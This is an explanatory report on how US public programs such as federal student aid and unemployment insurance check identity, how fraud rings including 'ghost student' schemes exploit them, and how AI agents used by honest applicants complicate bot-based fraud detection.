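# Telling legitimate AI agents from fraudulent ones in public programs that check identity

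## How public programs check identity, and what an AI agent changes

Public programs such as student aid, unemployment insurance and food assistance pay people who apply and qualify. In the United States people regularly apply online, so the agency has to use a form, some records and perhaps a photograph to judge whether applicants are who they claim to be. Fraud rings now use AI to pass those checks in bulk. Honest applicants are also starting to use AI agents to fill out the same forms. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task with little step-by-step instruction. An agency that allows all automation will pay the rings, but blocking all of it will turn away some people the agency owes money to.

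Federal Student Aid, an office of the Department of Education, oversaw $131.1 billion in aid to 10.5 million students in fiscal year 2025, according to Congressional Digest's *Student Financial Aid* (2026).

### Five questions about one applicant

A student who wants a Pell Grant for community college applies through the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). The grant is a need-based federal award that she will not have to repay, and the same form gives access to federal loans. The newest form opened on 23 September 2026 and takes about 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *'We've simplified it'* (2026). More than 99% of students file online, according to Federal Student Aid's *The Application Process*, a handbook chapter for college aid offices, and a student may well receive the money without meeting anyone.

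An applicant for federal student aid first opens a StudentAid.gov account with her name, date of birth and Social Security number. The Social Security Administration compares these with its records to check that such a person exists. While the match is pending, she can submit the aid form, but the Department of Education cannot yet fetch her tax data.

A successful match shows that the details are correct, but not who entered them or whether the applicant is the person they describe. According to Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026), the Department of Education has since April 2026 asked applicants it ranks as high risk to show an identity document and appear on camera, with the college's aid office as the fallback.

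To check whether she has already applied and is eligible, the department looks up her history in its own student loan database and compares her details with Veterans Affairs records and a Homeland Security database of noncitizens. Her income comes directly from the tax authority, and she can neither see nor edit the imported figures.

The department relies on the student's account to establish that she authorised the application. Her username and password are her legal signature, and Federal Student Aid's *Steps for Parents* tells families not to share them, even between parent and child. A parent cannot open the account for her, and a college aid officer cannot consent on her behalf to the release of her tax data.

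The paper FAFSA has a section for helpers. According to Federal Student Aid's *Filling Out the FAFSA Form*, anyone who completes part of the form for the applicant must sign it and give a name, an address and an identifying number. Paid preparers are illegal. The 2026–27 online form, which nearly every student uses, has no such section, so a helper, whether human or software, has nowhere to disclose its involvement.

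### Identity proofing and authentication

Identity proofing means establishing that an applicant is a particular real person. It usually happens once, when she opens an account or makes a claim. The standard American reference is a set of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current revision, finished in July 2025 after almost four years and nearly 6,000 public comments, added controls against deepfakes and other forged media (NIST, 2025).

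NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide proofing into three steps:

1. Resolution: the agency collects enough documents and details to single out one individual among the people it serves.
2. Validation: it confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, for instance by comparing a driver's licence number with the records of the state that issued it.
3. Verification: it confirms that the person presenting the documents is their rightful owner.

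For the student, resolution distinguishes her from everyone else who shares her name, validation shows that her licence is real, and verification matches the face on camera to the licence.

None of this settles whether she is entitled to the grant, a question NIST leaves outside its scope. The BalanceID Project's *Digital Identity 101* (2025), a draft guide for benefits agencies by NIST and two partner organisations, likewise distinguishes identity data, such as a date of birth, from eligibility data, such as income. It warns that requiring proof of identity before a person can submit a form in effect makes that proof a condition of eligibility, which federal law typically does not require.

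Authentication checks that a returning user is the same person the agency proofed or registered earlier, for example with a password or a code sent to a phone. It doesn't correct errors in proofing, so a thief who opened an account in someone else's name can log in for years. Many programs also authenticate applicants without having proofed them. Of 162 online benefits applications that the Digital Benefits Network at Georgetown University reviewed in 2024, 75% required an account. But even in unemployment insurance, where proofing is most common, only 58% of applications were known to require proofing in order to apply, though the true share may be higher.

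NIST grades identity proofing by identity assurance level, or IAL. At IAL1, the applicant presents one piece of evidence, and the agency checks her core details against a reliable source and takes some step to confirm that they belong to her. NIST designed this level to limit automated mass enrolment and to protect against invented identities and the use of leaked personal data. IAL2 requires more or stronger evidence and a stricter test of ownership, but the applicant can still do everything from home. IAL3 requires her to attend on site, supervised by a trained staff member, and to provide a biometric sample such as a fingerprint. Authentication has its own levels, as does federation, in which one service accepts a login verified by another.

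### The usual checks and what they miss

Agencies build proofing out of a handful of checks, and each one works only for an applicant who fits a certain description.

| Check | What happens | Works only if the applicant... |
|---|---|---|
| Database matching | The agency compares her details with government or commercial records | appears in those records correctly, and nobody else is using her details |
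| Knowledge questions | She answers questions about, say, her credit history | has such a history, and nobody else can find the answers |
| Document photo with selfie | Software compares her face with the picture on her identity document | has a photo document and a camera, and is the one in front of it |
| In-person visit | Staff look at her and her document together | can get to the office while it is open |

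Knowledge questions have lost the most value as an identity check. Sorrell (2024) notes in *Digital Identity in Public Benefits* that data breaches have exposed many of the answers, and that the questions can block people with little credit history and immigrant parents applying for their children. NIST now forbids using them for identity verification. Yet the student aid system still uses questions from the credit bureau TransUnion to verify people without a Social Security number. That group includes some parents, as well as students from Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, who seem unlikely to have long American credit files.

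Agencies can relax the other requirements. According to Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), an applicant may borrow a phone for the FAFSA camera check, and a college must offer an alternative to a student who cannot appear in person. Audits and laboratory tests can measure how often each check fails in practice.

The checks also differ in which frauds they catch. A stolen identity is a real person's data used without permission. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often assembled from real and false data, such as a genuine Social Security number under a made-up name. Validation should stop synthetic identities, because no authoritative record should match the whole set of details. It does little against a thief who has a real person's correct details, so only verification can stop that claim. Against synthetic identities, NIST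 recommends collecting documents and checking official records, including death records. Against identity theft, it mainly recommends comparing faces, confirming that a live person is present, and sending a notice to the real person's address, which doesn't help with a synthetic identity because there is no real person to notify.

Some frauds use real identities with their owners' consent. The infographic *How to Spot a Student Aid Fraud Ring!* notes that some of the applicants in a ring are willing participants. A man who lends his own name, face and licence to a scheme and falsely claims to be a student will still pass identity checks at any assurance level.

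### What an agent changes

Traditional scripts have long filled in forms by repeating steps that a programmer fixed in advance, but an AI agent can read an unfamiliar page and work out what to enter. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that modern agents, unlike earlier scripts and bots, acquire login credentials, build up context in memory and take irreversible actions at machine speed.

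An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation responsible for what it does. The agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, and any authority it has comes from the principal. Identity proofing therefore cannot apply to the agent. NIST restricts the word "person" to natural persons. Its guidelines define four supporting roles in the proofing process, including a translator or similar assistant and a reference who vouches for the applicant, but none of these roles involves acting in the applicant's place.

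Using an agent doesn't change most of what the department needs to know about the student, such as whether she exists and what her income is. If the department needs to check her face, she can do that on her phone in a minute and leave the rest to the agent. Authorisation is harder to establish, because the department receives the same correct password whether the student typed it, her agent typed it on her instructions, or a thief did. By giving her agent the password, she also arguably breaks the rule against sharing it, even though she wanted everything on the form submitted.

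The cases fall into a two-by-two table. An applicant is "entitled" if she is real, eligible, applying in her own name, and not collecting twice. When an agent submits the application, the principal must meet these conditions.

| | Acts directly | Acts through an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Entitled** | A student fills in her own FAFSA | A student has an agent fill in her FAFSA from her documents |
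| **Not entitled** | A thief types a stolen name and number into the form | A ring has agents file hundreds of forms under stolen or synthetic identities |

"Is this a bot?" sorts the columns. The program needs to sort the rows.

For a long time the difference between an automated benefits claim and a fraudulent one hardly mattered, because few honest people had any reason to automate their claims. NIST still recommends bot detection against mass enrolment, giving the example of bots that submit benefits claims with stolen data. But once honest applicants use agents too, even a perfect bot detector blocks them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency receives 10,000 applications, 9,000 honest and 1,000 fraudulent, and agents file all the fraudulent ones. If no honest applicant uses an agent, a perfect detector blocks only the 1,000 frauds. If one honest applicant in ten uses an agent,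 it blocks 1,900 applications, 900 of them from people the agency should pay. If the fraudsters then hire people to type half of their forms, it blocks only 500 frauds and the same 900 honest applications.

Knowing which agent is being used does not help an agency much, because a student and a fraud ring can use copies of the same product. The agency would learn more from a delegation credential, a signed and revocable statement that a principal has allowed an agent to take specified actions, but only if the agency also knows that the principal is real and entitled.

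### Why emergency benefits and open-enrolment colleges are exposed

Fraud of this kind is most profitable where money moves quickly, nobody has to appear in person, and the program must accept everyone who qualifies. Emergency unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic met all three conditions. Sorrell describes how organised criminal groups targeted state agencies as new programs such as Pandemic Unemployment Assistance opened and existing safeguards, including employer verification, fell away. When no employer confirms a claimant's work history, an agency has little to rely on beyond what the claimant enters and whatever records it can match. Many states responded by adding identity checks during the emergency.

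Open-enrolment colleges have a similar weakness all year round. They admit nearly anyone who applies, so an invented student needs no grades or references, and in an online course the student's physical absence goes unnoticed. The college takes its tuition out of the aid and refunds the balance to the student, which at a cheap college can be much of the award. Fraud rings enrol fake students, known as ghost students, to collect this refund. The law forbids any fee for processing a FAFSA, and an AI agent can do most of the typing, so each additional application takes a ring little money or effort.

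Fraud rings imitate the students these colleges exist to serve. The warning signs in the fraud-ring infographic include a first semester at the college, a family income low enough for a Pell Grant, no transfer credits and a refund due. Many honest first-year students fit that description, and the infographic cautions that no single sign is proof. A stronger sign is that a student stops attending once the refund arrives, but by then it is too late to prevent the loss.

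Fraud in distance education was a known problem before the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Education's inspector general was already calling it a "serious vulnerability" in 2011, as eCampus News' *Probe finds fraud in U.S. distance education* (2011) reported. The department under President Trump blames the Biden administration, which during the pandemic required less than one percent of students to verify their identity after filing the FAFSA. That may well have made the problem worse. A federal check on the FAFSA would still miss ghost students who never apply for federal aid and want state grants, the college's own aid or access to its resources. Colleges remain responsible for those cases, as CC Daily's *ED’s plan to weed out fake student aid applications* (2026) points out.

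## Ghost students: what prosecutions and aid records show

Criminal investigators can trace a ghost student scheme from a bank account back to the college that paid into it, and then to the application that released the money, so their cases show stages that no aid office sees on its own. The fullest official description comes from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In July 2026, after consulting the FBI and the Department of Education's inspector general, it warned banks about the schemes (FinCEN, 2026). Three months later, the Justice Department announced the first charges in Operation Ghostbusters, a nationwide investigation.

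### From stolen data to a transfer abroad

A fraud ring needs a real person's name, date of birth and Social Security number. Kenyan groups bought these details on the dark web, according to *How “Sharp Boys” in Nairobi Exploited America’s Student Loan System* (Olage, 2026). There is no identity check at this stage because nobody has applied for anything yet, and the official accounts describe no use of AI in it.

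People who never went to college make convenient victims because, with no record in the Department of Education's student loan database, they look the same as new students. Colin McDonald, the assistant attorney general who announced the October charges, described a man who went straight from high school to work and later found his name on a loan from a distant college, according to WRGA's *DOJ's 'Operation Ghostbusters' targets massive student-aid fraud scheme built on fake enrollees* (2026). Other victims did attend college, including Murat Mayor, a 58-year-old business analyst with a doctorate, according to *Inside the 'ghost student' scam that uses identity theft* (Osunsami, Bruggeman and Kohlberg, 2026). A rule that flagged only applicants without a college record would miss his case.

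The ring then opens a StudentAid.gov account in the victim's name and files the FAFSA. The details match Social Security records because they are genuine. For several years, most applicants faced no further identity check. Nicholas Kent, the department's under secretary, said it had gone from verifying about 30% of potential borrowers to 1%, according to 6abc's *'Ghost students' stealing millions in college financial aid*. The document and camera check for high-risk applicants began only in April 2026, about five years after investigators say the fraud started.

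FinCEN says that fraudsters may use AI or other tools to forge documents that mix stolen details with invented ones. When the department verified so few borrowers, a ring would rarely have needed a forged document for the FAFSA, though a college or a bank might still have asked for one. McDonald said that some rings use "super intelligence" to fill out college applications. He seems to have meant ordinary AI. A Treasury announcement of October 2026, reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *IMHO* (2026), uses "super intelligence" in a sentence about forged documents where FinCEN's alert used "artificial intelligence".

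Much of the evidence of automation concerns the next step, admission to an open-enrolment college. *Ghost Students*, by the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General, defines ghost students to include the bots that scammers use to gain admission. Olage writes that the authorities found bots that had created thousands of fake enrolments, some with dead people's Social Security numbers. Neither account specifies whether these bots were fixed scripts or AI agents, though a script would be enough to complete an application form that looks the same every time.

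Once a college admits a ghost student, the ring has to keep it enrolled. According to FinCEN, a student must stay for 60% of the term to receive the full refund, which often means handing in some work. FinCEN says that rings may use chatbots for this, and that the FBI knows of rings that pay people to do it. Writers in Nairobi were already doing coursework for students overseas, and according to Olage, the rings hired them to attend online classes and complete assignments for small fees. The main identity check at this stage is usually the college login, which authenticates whoever set up the account, in this case the ring. McDonald said that some rings create the appearance of a student in an online classroom, so a teacher who sees someone on a video call can't be sure the student is real.

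The college pays the refund by bank deposit, by cheque or through a payment company. The payment company emails the address on file, which the ring controls, and typically asks only for routing and account numbers. FinCEN reports that refunds often reach accounts with no visible connection to the student. The program checks a name at the start but apparently doesn't compare it with the account holder's name before paying.

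Banks also check identity when they open an account, so a ring has to get past that check too. Some rings use a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. A mule can pass the bank's check honestly, with an account in her own name. Other rings open accounts under fake identities, or pay criminal brokers a percentage to do so. Some rings send refunds for many students to one account, which a bank can notice, but FinCEN says that more sophisticated rings now use a separate account for each student. Comparing the account holder's name with the student's would expose many mules, but it wouldn't expose an account that a ring had opened in the same stolen name as the student's.

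The money then leaves the country by wire, through money transfer firms or as cryptocurrency. It may first pass through a shell company, which has a bank account but no real business. Nobody checks the student's identity at this point, and the only safeguard is the bank's duty to report suspicious transactions. According to official reports, the rings use AI to help with forms, documents and coursework but still depend on people to hold bank accounts and move the money.

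### Operation Ghostbusters

The October 2026 charges concern five defendants in three states. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) reports that their schemes appear unrelated and involved a combined $2.9 million.

In Virginia, a grand jury indicted a Kenyan national who allegedly received about $1.44 million through more than 700 refund deposits, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). At roughly $2,000 per deposit, a ring needs a steady supply of fake students or has to keep the same ones enrolled for several terms to collect that much. Prosecutors also allege that the defendant helped move at least $1.3 million through American and Kenyan accounts in thousands of transfers.

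The three New Jersey defendants allegedly worked with people in Kenya to obtain more than $1 million. Prosecutors say the defendants received the refunds in American bank accounts, kept a share and sent the rest to associates of a purported safari company.

The Nebraska case is much smaller, but it shows in the most detail how a scheme works. Prosecutors charged Francis Mogambi, a nursing assistant in Lincoln, with five counts of theft of government money and five of aggravated identity theft. They allege that between November 2025 and May 2026 he and associates in Kenya enrolled people under stolen identities and redirected their aid cheques to him, and that he kept 30% and sent on the rest. The intended loss was $20,000, according to *Lincoln Man Faces Federal Charges in Student Aid Fraud Investigation* (Adcox, 2026). Mogambi has pleaded not guilty.

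The Justice Department also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency, which it called its first international seizure of this kind in Kenya. In December 2026, Kenyan police arrested five people over alleged fraud involving $1.8 million in student aid. *Operation Ghostbusters* (McClallen, 2026) reports that police took more than 30 digital devices, three vehicles and $16,000 in cash. The suspects allegedly moved the refunds through mule accounts into cryptocurrency, then through companies in both countries into vehicles, land and other property. The $1.8 million may overlap with the sums in the October charges, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

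As far as the published accounts show, no identity check on an application exposed any of these schemes. The wider investigation began when the Department of Education's inspector general referred a case to the FBI's Richmond office. Investigators then worked partly from data to identify 830,840 student aid accounts as potentially fraudulent. In September and October 2026, they recommended that the department disable those accounts.

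To detect this kind of fraud, FinCEN told banks to look for unrelated students who share an account, refunds that leave an account almost as soon as they arrive, and groups of accounts opened within a short time or accessed from the same device.

In Nebraska, investigators traced cheques to Mogambi's home, and in April 2026 his roommate reported him. Court records describe an attempt to recruit the roommate into the scheme, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). The roommate's report probably didn't start the case, because a Nebraska investigator had already contacted one of the victims around the turn of the year.

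Most of this evidence exists only after a college has paid. A pattern of shared bank accounts can help convict a ring and stop its next refund, but it appears too late to stop the first ones.

### What the totals count

Published totals for student aid fraud run from $13 million to $1 billion, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $32 million | Losses the Justice Department has identified in schemes like those it charged | Traced |
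| Nearly $130 million | Money associated with the 830,840 suspect accounts | Suspected |
| More than $200 million | The Justice Department's estimate for the wider fraud | Suspected |
| About $270 million | Bank activity that may involve student aid fraud | Suspected |
| More than $350 million | Ghost student fraud that the government has uncovered in five years | Known to investigators, with the share proved in court unclear |
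| Nearly $90 million | Federal aid paid out during the pandemic-era pause in checks | Paid, to suspected scammers |
| $13 million | State and federal money lost at California colleges in 2024 | Reported loss |
| $1 billion | Fraud the Department of Education says it stopped in 2025 | Prevented |

In November 2026, Heith Janke, who runs the FBI's criminal division, told ABC News that 830,000 fraudulent accounts had stolen more than $130 million. The Justice Department had been more careful in October, when it called the accounts "potentially fraudulent" and associated them with nearly $130 million. By the department's wording, $130 million is the loss if every suspect account turns out to be fraudulent.

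The more careful version is better supported, but in either case the number of accounts is a poor guide to the amount of money involved. $130 million spread over 830,840 accounts is about $156 each, while the Virginia deposits averaged around $2,000. If other refunds were about that size, at most about one suspect account in thirteen could have collected a refund. The rest presumably failed at some later step, or nobody used them to claim anything.

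The $32 million is the firmest national figure for this type of scheme, but it will probably grow. McDonald says the investigation that produced it began in earnest only in April 2026, and by mid-November the FBI had 47 investigations open, up from "more than 40" in late October.

It is unclear how much of the $350 million is proven fraud. Jason Williams, the assistant inspector general for investigations at the Department of Education, gave the figure and described it as only "what we know, and what we have adjudicated", according to The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*. The word "adjudicated" suggests the fraud was proven, but Olage mentions about $350 million in suspicious transactions that federal investigators are still examining. If this is the same money, much of it remains unproven.

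The Treasury's $270 million figure is based on leads from nearly 100 reports that banks filed after FinCEN's July alert. The reports cover more than 20,000 transactions since February 2026, averaging about $13,500 each, several times the size of a typical Virginia refund. One possible reason is that banks also report onward transfers, so the same dollars could appear more than once as they move between accounts. The Treasury passed the reports to law enforcement as tips and cautions that they don't show the full scope of the fraud.

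The U.S. Department of Education says it started a national identity verification effort in June 2025 and within a week had flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities on current FAFSA forms. Some of these may have belonged to honest applicants.

The nearly $90 million had already been paid to people the department suspects of fraud. California Insider reported that it includes more than $30 million sent to dead people between 2022 and 2025. The department found those payments by comparing its records with Social Security data. A death record is better evidence than a risk score because, if the record is right, the named student cannot have applied.

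Calculating the $1 billion requires assuming how many of the blocked applicants were thieves and how much each would have collected without the department's checks. If an honest student gives up after being flagged, the aid they would have received could be counted as money saved. By October 2026, Education Secretary Linda McMahon was citing more than $2 billion in less than two years.

The U.S. Department of Education also counts savings unrelated to false identities. Its April 2026 list includes more than $10 million from enforcing the lifetime limit on Pell Grants and more than $30 million from sharing data with the Social Security Administration, partly by stopping payments to the dead. The $30 million figure is the same size as the past loss to dead recipients, so it is hard to tell whether the department is counting future payments it avoided or old ones it discovered.

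State figures for prevented fraud are also hard to compare with reported losses. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) puts prevented fraud at more than $31 million for Louisiana, $28 million for Connecticut, $24 million for Colorado and $22 million for Georgia. Louisiana's figure is more than twice what California's colleges reportedly lost in 2024, but it measures blocked claims rather than money lost, so it doesn't show that Louisiana was the bigger target.

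### California's fake applications

The most quoted fraud rate in the country comes from California, where community colleges identified 31.4% of their 2024 applications as fraudulent, according to The College Investor, a personal finance site. The site also reports roughly 1.2 million bogus applications and 223,000 "confirmed" fake enrolments across 116 campuses. "Suspected" would be a safer word than "confirmed", since colleges have rarely proved that the students they drop as fake are fake.

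The losses were far smaller than the fraud rate suggests. Hayes (2026), in *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid*, reports that $13 million in state and federal funds was lost in 2024. That is about $11 per fraudulent application, or $58 per fake enrolment. At $2,000 each, $13 million would cover about 6,500 refunds, equal to about 3% of the fake enrolments.

The great majority of fake applicants in California apparently never collected any aid. The colleges caught many of them before payment, and others may never have asked for aid, since some people enrol only to get a college email address. The 31.4% figure is a reasonable measure of how much checking the colleges have to do but a poor guide to how much money they lose.

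The rate also varies a good deal between colleges. The Community College of Philadelphia found more than 600 fraudulent applications in 2025, about 5% of its total, and cancelled over $600,000 in aid, according to 6abc. The College of Southern Nevada wrote off $7.4 million in one semester, Olage reports, more than half of what all of California's colleges reportedly lost in a year. Either fraud rings hit the Nevada college exceptionally hard, or its write-off includes costs, such as unpaid tuition, that California's figure leaves out.

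### Victims and lost class places

Victims may learn of the fraud only when they find a debt in their name. Tony Rice, a 33-year-old cybersecurity professional in Wisconsin and one of Mogambi's alleged victims, told ABC News that an investigator in Nebraska informed him that criminals had enrolled him in college. He later learned that someone had applied for about $10,000 in student loans in his name. He now has to repay the money or get the loans removed from his credit record, and missed payments can damage his credit in the meantime. NewsNation's *‘Ghost students’ scam targeting federal student loans* describes victims who spend months on the phone to clear such loans.

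FinCEN adds that some victims are minors, and that victims can become ineligible for federal aid. Losing aid is worst for someone who is about to start college and needs the money. Mayor ran into trouble in the autumn of 2025, when he and his son, a high school senior, tried to apply for aid. A system that looks for duplicate claims can mistake the real person for the second one using the name. That person then has to prove their identity to the program that already accepted the thief's claim.

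Ghost students also take limited class places from real students, a harm that the dollar totals don't include. Santiago Canyon College in California dropped more than 10,000 enrolments belonging to thousands of fake students, according to Fortune (2025). One ghost can enrol in several classes, so each may block more than one real student. The college brought in an AI firm, and ghost enrolments fell from 14,000 to fewer than 3,000 by spring 2025. Removing a ghost mid-term doesn't help a student who needed the class and has already made other plans.

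### AI's share, and the schemes nobody caught

The published totals don't separate losses involving AI from other losses. FinCEN says only that rings "may" use chatbots for coursework, citing an Associated Press story. It cites the FBI's own knowledge for its statement that paid accomplices do the same work. McDonald said "some" schemes used AI. The charges against the five defendants, as reported by allAfrica and ABC News, describe stolen identities, bank deposits and transfers, but don't mention AI.

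Older cases show that a ring can do all of this by hand. FinCEN describes a woman in North Carolina who enrolled about 80 people at several community colleges between 2016 and 2023. She filed their FAFSA forms, hid her role as preparer, and posed as the students in class and in messages to the colleges. The government paid more than $3.5 million, and a judge sentenced her to five years in prison. For most of that time, the public had no access to chatbots that could write passable coursework.

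She enrolled straw students, people who willingly lend their real identities to a scheme, usually for a fee, and so pass identity checks.

In another case, a financial adviser at a university worked with others to recruit more than 60 straw students between about 2006 and 2021. They offered to help with coursework for a fee and took a share of the loan refunds. FinCEN warns that staff who join a scheme can also alter a student's records. This is a weakness in any system that relies on the college to confirm a student's identity, as the federal check does when it sends applicants to the aid office.

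The North Carolina case came to about $44,000 per straw student over seven years. A scheme that depends on one person's labour has to get a lot of money out of each name. If software fills in the forms and writes the essays, a ring can profit from a single $2,000 refund and move on to the next name. Making such small refunds profitable is probably AI's main effect on student aid fraud, but this is an inference from costs. Nobody has published a comparison of rings that use AI with rings that don't.

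Prosecutions are a poor sample for settling the matter because they include only fraud that somebody noticed. This is true even of cases larger than the October ones, such as fraud at over 100 schools in 24 states that targeted more than $16 million in aid, according to the U.S. Department of Education. Investigators are more likely to find a ring that reuses a bank account, has cheques sent to a home address or tries to recruit a roommate. A ring that keeps a separate account for each student and stops after one term is harder to detect, and no one knows how many of those there are.

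Court records probably understate how much ghost-student rings use AI. Every essay writer or mule a ring hires is a possible witness. A ring that replaces its essay writers with a chatbot has fewer people who could report it, so the cases that reach court may well involve more human labour than is typical of the fraud as a whole.

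## Benefits fraud and mass account creation: what investigations and market data show

American unemployment insurance lost far more to fraud during the pandemic than investigators have found in student aid. The main emergency programs ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so their records show what fraud rings could do with stolen data and ordinary software.

Other fraudsters want an account itself, or a scarce appointment to resell, rather than a benefit payment. Checks that would stop a benefits thief often miss these schemes.

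### Stolen identities in pandemic unemployment insurance

Checking unemployment claims with employers also helps catch stolen identities, since an employer is likely to object when a current employee appears to have filed a claim. Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in March 2020 for the self-employed and others outside the regular system, so the state often had no employer to ask.

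*Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how claims worked in the program's first nine months. Applicants filed a form and certified their own work history and eligibility, and the state approved the claim and paid. Each week, applicants certified again that they still qualified.

A thief with a stolen name and Social Security number could make the same declarations, and a match with Social Security records wouldn't expose him.

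Backdating made a successful claim worth more. Benefits were payable from 27 January 2020, but many states did not start paying until May, so a claim filed on 25 May could cover 17 past weeks. At the program's average rate of $232 a week, that came to about $3,900. The first payment could be smaller because most states began by paying everyone the minimum, but Congress had also added $600 a week through July. A thief could collect months of benefits before the real person heard about the claim.

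Each state ran its own program, so a thief could also use one identity in several states. Two states could each confirm that the applicant existed without learning of the other's claim, unless both used a shared matching system such as the Integrity Data Hub, which the association of state workforce agencies runs. In April 2020, only about half of the states that later answered a GAO survey were using it.

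The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2022) identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments by looking for four warning signs. About $29.0 billion went to people who filed in more than one state and $16.3 billion to claims with suspicious email accounts, according to Straight Arrow News' *$45.6 billion in COVID-19 unemployment payments identified potentially fraudulent*. The remaining $400 million or so involved the Social Security numbers of dead people and federal prisoners.

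The Washington Times (2022) reported nearly 1 million claims in the multistate group, an average of roughly $29,000 each. Some may have been honest, because someone who moved during the pandemic could properly have claimed in one state and then in another, though not in both at once.

The shared email address is harder to explain innocently. In a sample of payments that GAO reviewed, one address was associated with more than 2,000 other payments. An agency can detect this without asking anyone for an identity document, but only if it compares claims with one another instead of checking each applicant separately.

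Criminal groups abroad committed some of this fraud by filing claims under stolen identities, according to an early Secret Service analysis cited in *Unemployment Insurance*, Dodaro's (2023) testimony to Congress as head of GAO. He also lists frauds by prison inmates, by government employees who misused their positions, and by real people who lied about their income.

### The $100 billion to $135 billion estimate

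Fraud across all unemployment programs from April 2020 to May 2023 likely totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

GAO matched a sample of payments against other federal databases and reviewed those that the inspector general's analysis had flagged for signs of fraud. It then scaled up the results using statistical sampling and imputation (estimating unobserved values). GAO also built a model of claims and economic conditions, presumably to cover states and months that the sample didn't. The width of the range partly reflects a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the sample's size and design.

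The Department of Labor objected to GAO's method and said its estimate was probably too high. GAO disagreed, citing its use of several data sources and validity checks. There are too few proven cases to settle the dispute. By May 2023 the states had reported $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, about 4% to 5% of GAO's estimate, and had recovered $1.2 billion.

An earlier GAO estimate, from December 2022, was over $60 billion. GAO applied the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for regular unemployment insurance in 2021 to all the programs. The resulting figure was probably too low, because GAO later found higher fraud rates in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance than in the other programs.

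Both estimates include fraud other than identity theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* separates identity fraud from eligibility fraud, in which a real person lies to qualify, and GAO counts any willful misrepresentation as fraud. Better identity proofing could have prevented only part of the $100 billion to $135 billion, and GAO's published summary doesn't give the size of that part.

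Prosecutions cover only a small part of benefits fraud. Dodaro reports that by January 2023 the inspector general had opened more than 198,000 complaints and investigations, which had led to just over 1,200 indictments or initial charges.

### What the states added

In December 2020, Congress required applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to document their past work and states to have procedures for verifying identity. Many states had already begun to add checks. GAO surveyed state agencies in 2023 and received answers from 47 states and the District of Columbia.

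| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-issued identity document | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Outside identity verification company | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Integrity Data Hub | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Internet address of the device | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analysis across claims | 44% | 58% | 92% |

GAO didn't verify these answers, and a state could report a check that it applied to only some claims. If a state checks only new applications, it won't catch a thief whose claim it approved a month earlier and who only has to keep certifying each week. GAO lists as a key lesson that states may keep paying fraudulent claims they have already approved if they don't apply new checks to continuing claims.

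Officials in 14 states told GAO that the added checks had helped, but stronger evidence is hard to find. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (August 2025) examined how the department had overseen states' efforts against claims in dead people's names. According to The Dallas Express, it found that the department had given states claimant data and instructions but hadn't tracked how states used them. As a result, the department couldn't determine whether the Integrity Data Hub had prevented any fraud, although every state now takes part in it.

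These recent audits examine claims from the pandemic, so they can't show how much AI contributes to benefits fraud today. The pandemic cases show that fraud rings didn't need AI. A thief working by hand or with a simple script can file in two states, reuse an email address or enter a dead person's Social Security number.

AI could help thieves more now that agencies ask for documents. The Treasury has warned about forged documents in student aid, and the same technique should work equally well on a state agency that asks for pay records. This is a reason to expect AI in unemployment fraud, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it there.

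Cheaper labour probably matters less to fraud rings in unemployment insurance than in student aid, because a ring that can make $29,000 from a stolen identity can afford to pay someone to fill in the forms. Student aid rings have to keep their costs down when they make $2,000 from a ghost student.

### College accounts made for an email address

*Colleges have a new worry* (Gerut, 2025) reports that a college email address is useful even without financial aid, because it gets the holder discounts on laptops, software and music streaming. Scammers also use student identities to apply for jobs.

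An invented student works as well as a real one for this purpose. The fraudster isn't going to file a FAFSA, so the identity doesn't have to match a Social Security record, and he loses little if the college rejects most of his applications. But the applications have to look as though they came from different people.

Lane Community College in Oregon, which has about 5,000 students, received about 1,000 applications in one weekend in the autumn of 2022, soon after it simplified its application form. Staff could pick out hundreds of them because they had similar area codes, phone numbers and email addresses. The college disabled the new accounts and asked for more proof of identity.

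The next summer, fake students took places in courses that had no prerequisites. In the summer of 2024, about 300 more applications arrived at once, and the college dropped all the applicants from their classes. Craig Munson, the chief information security officer of Minnesota's state college system, told Gerut that made-up names and repeated addresses no longer work for attackers, who change tactics about every six months.

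Software that can write a different, believable history for each applicant would remove many of the repetitions that staff at Lane noticed. The software alone would not supply a working phone number for each applicant, but those are for sale.

### The price of a verified phone number

Many websites text a one-time code to each new user's phone to confirm that the user can receive messages at that number. Since most people have only one or two numbers, this check should also limit how many accounts one person can open. Vendors help customers get around it by selling them a temporary number for a chosen website and passing on the code that arrives. The numbers come from SIM farms, which run large banks of SIM cards.

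*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study by Cambridge researchers published in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records daily prices of account verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the index's description, quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, the researchers found 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. From the top ten, they chose five that published their prices and stock in a form a program could collect and whose verifications were of similar quality. The study itself used a year of data from four vendors, according to The Jerusalem Post.

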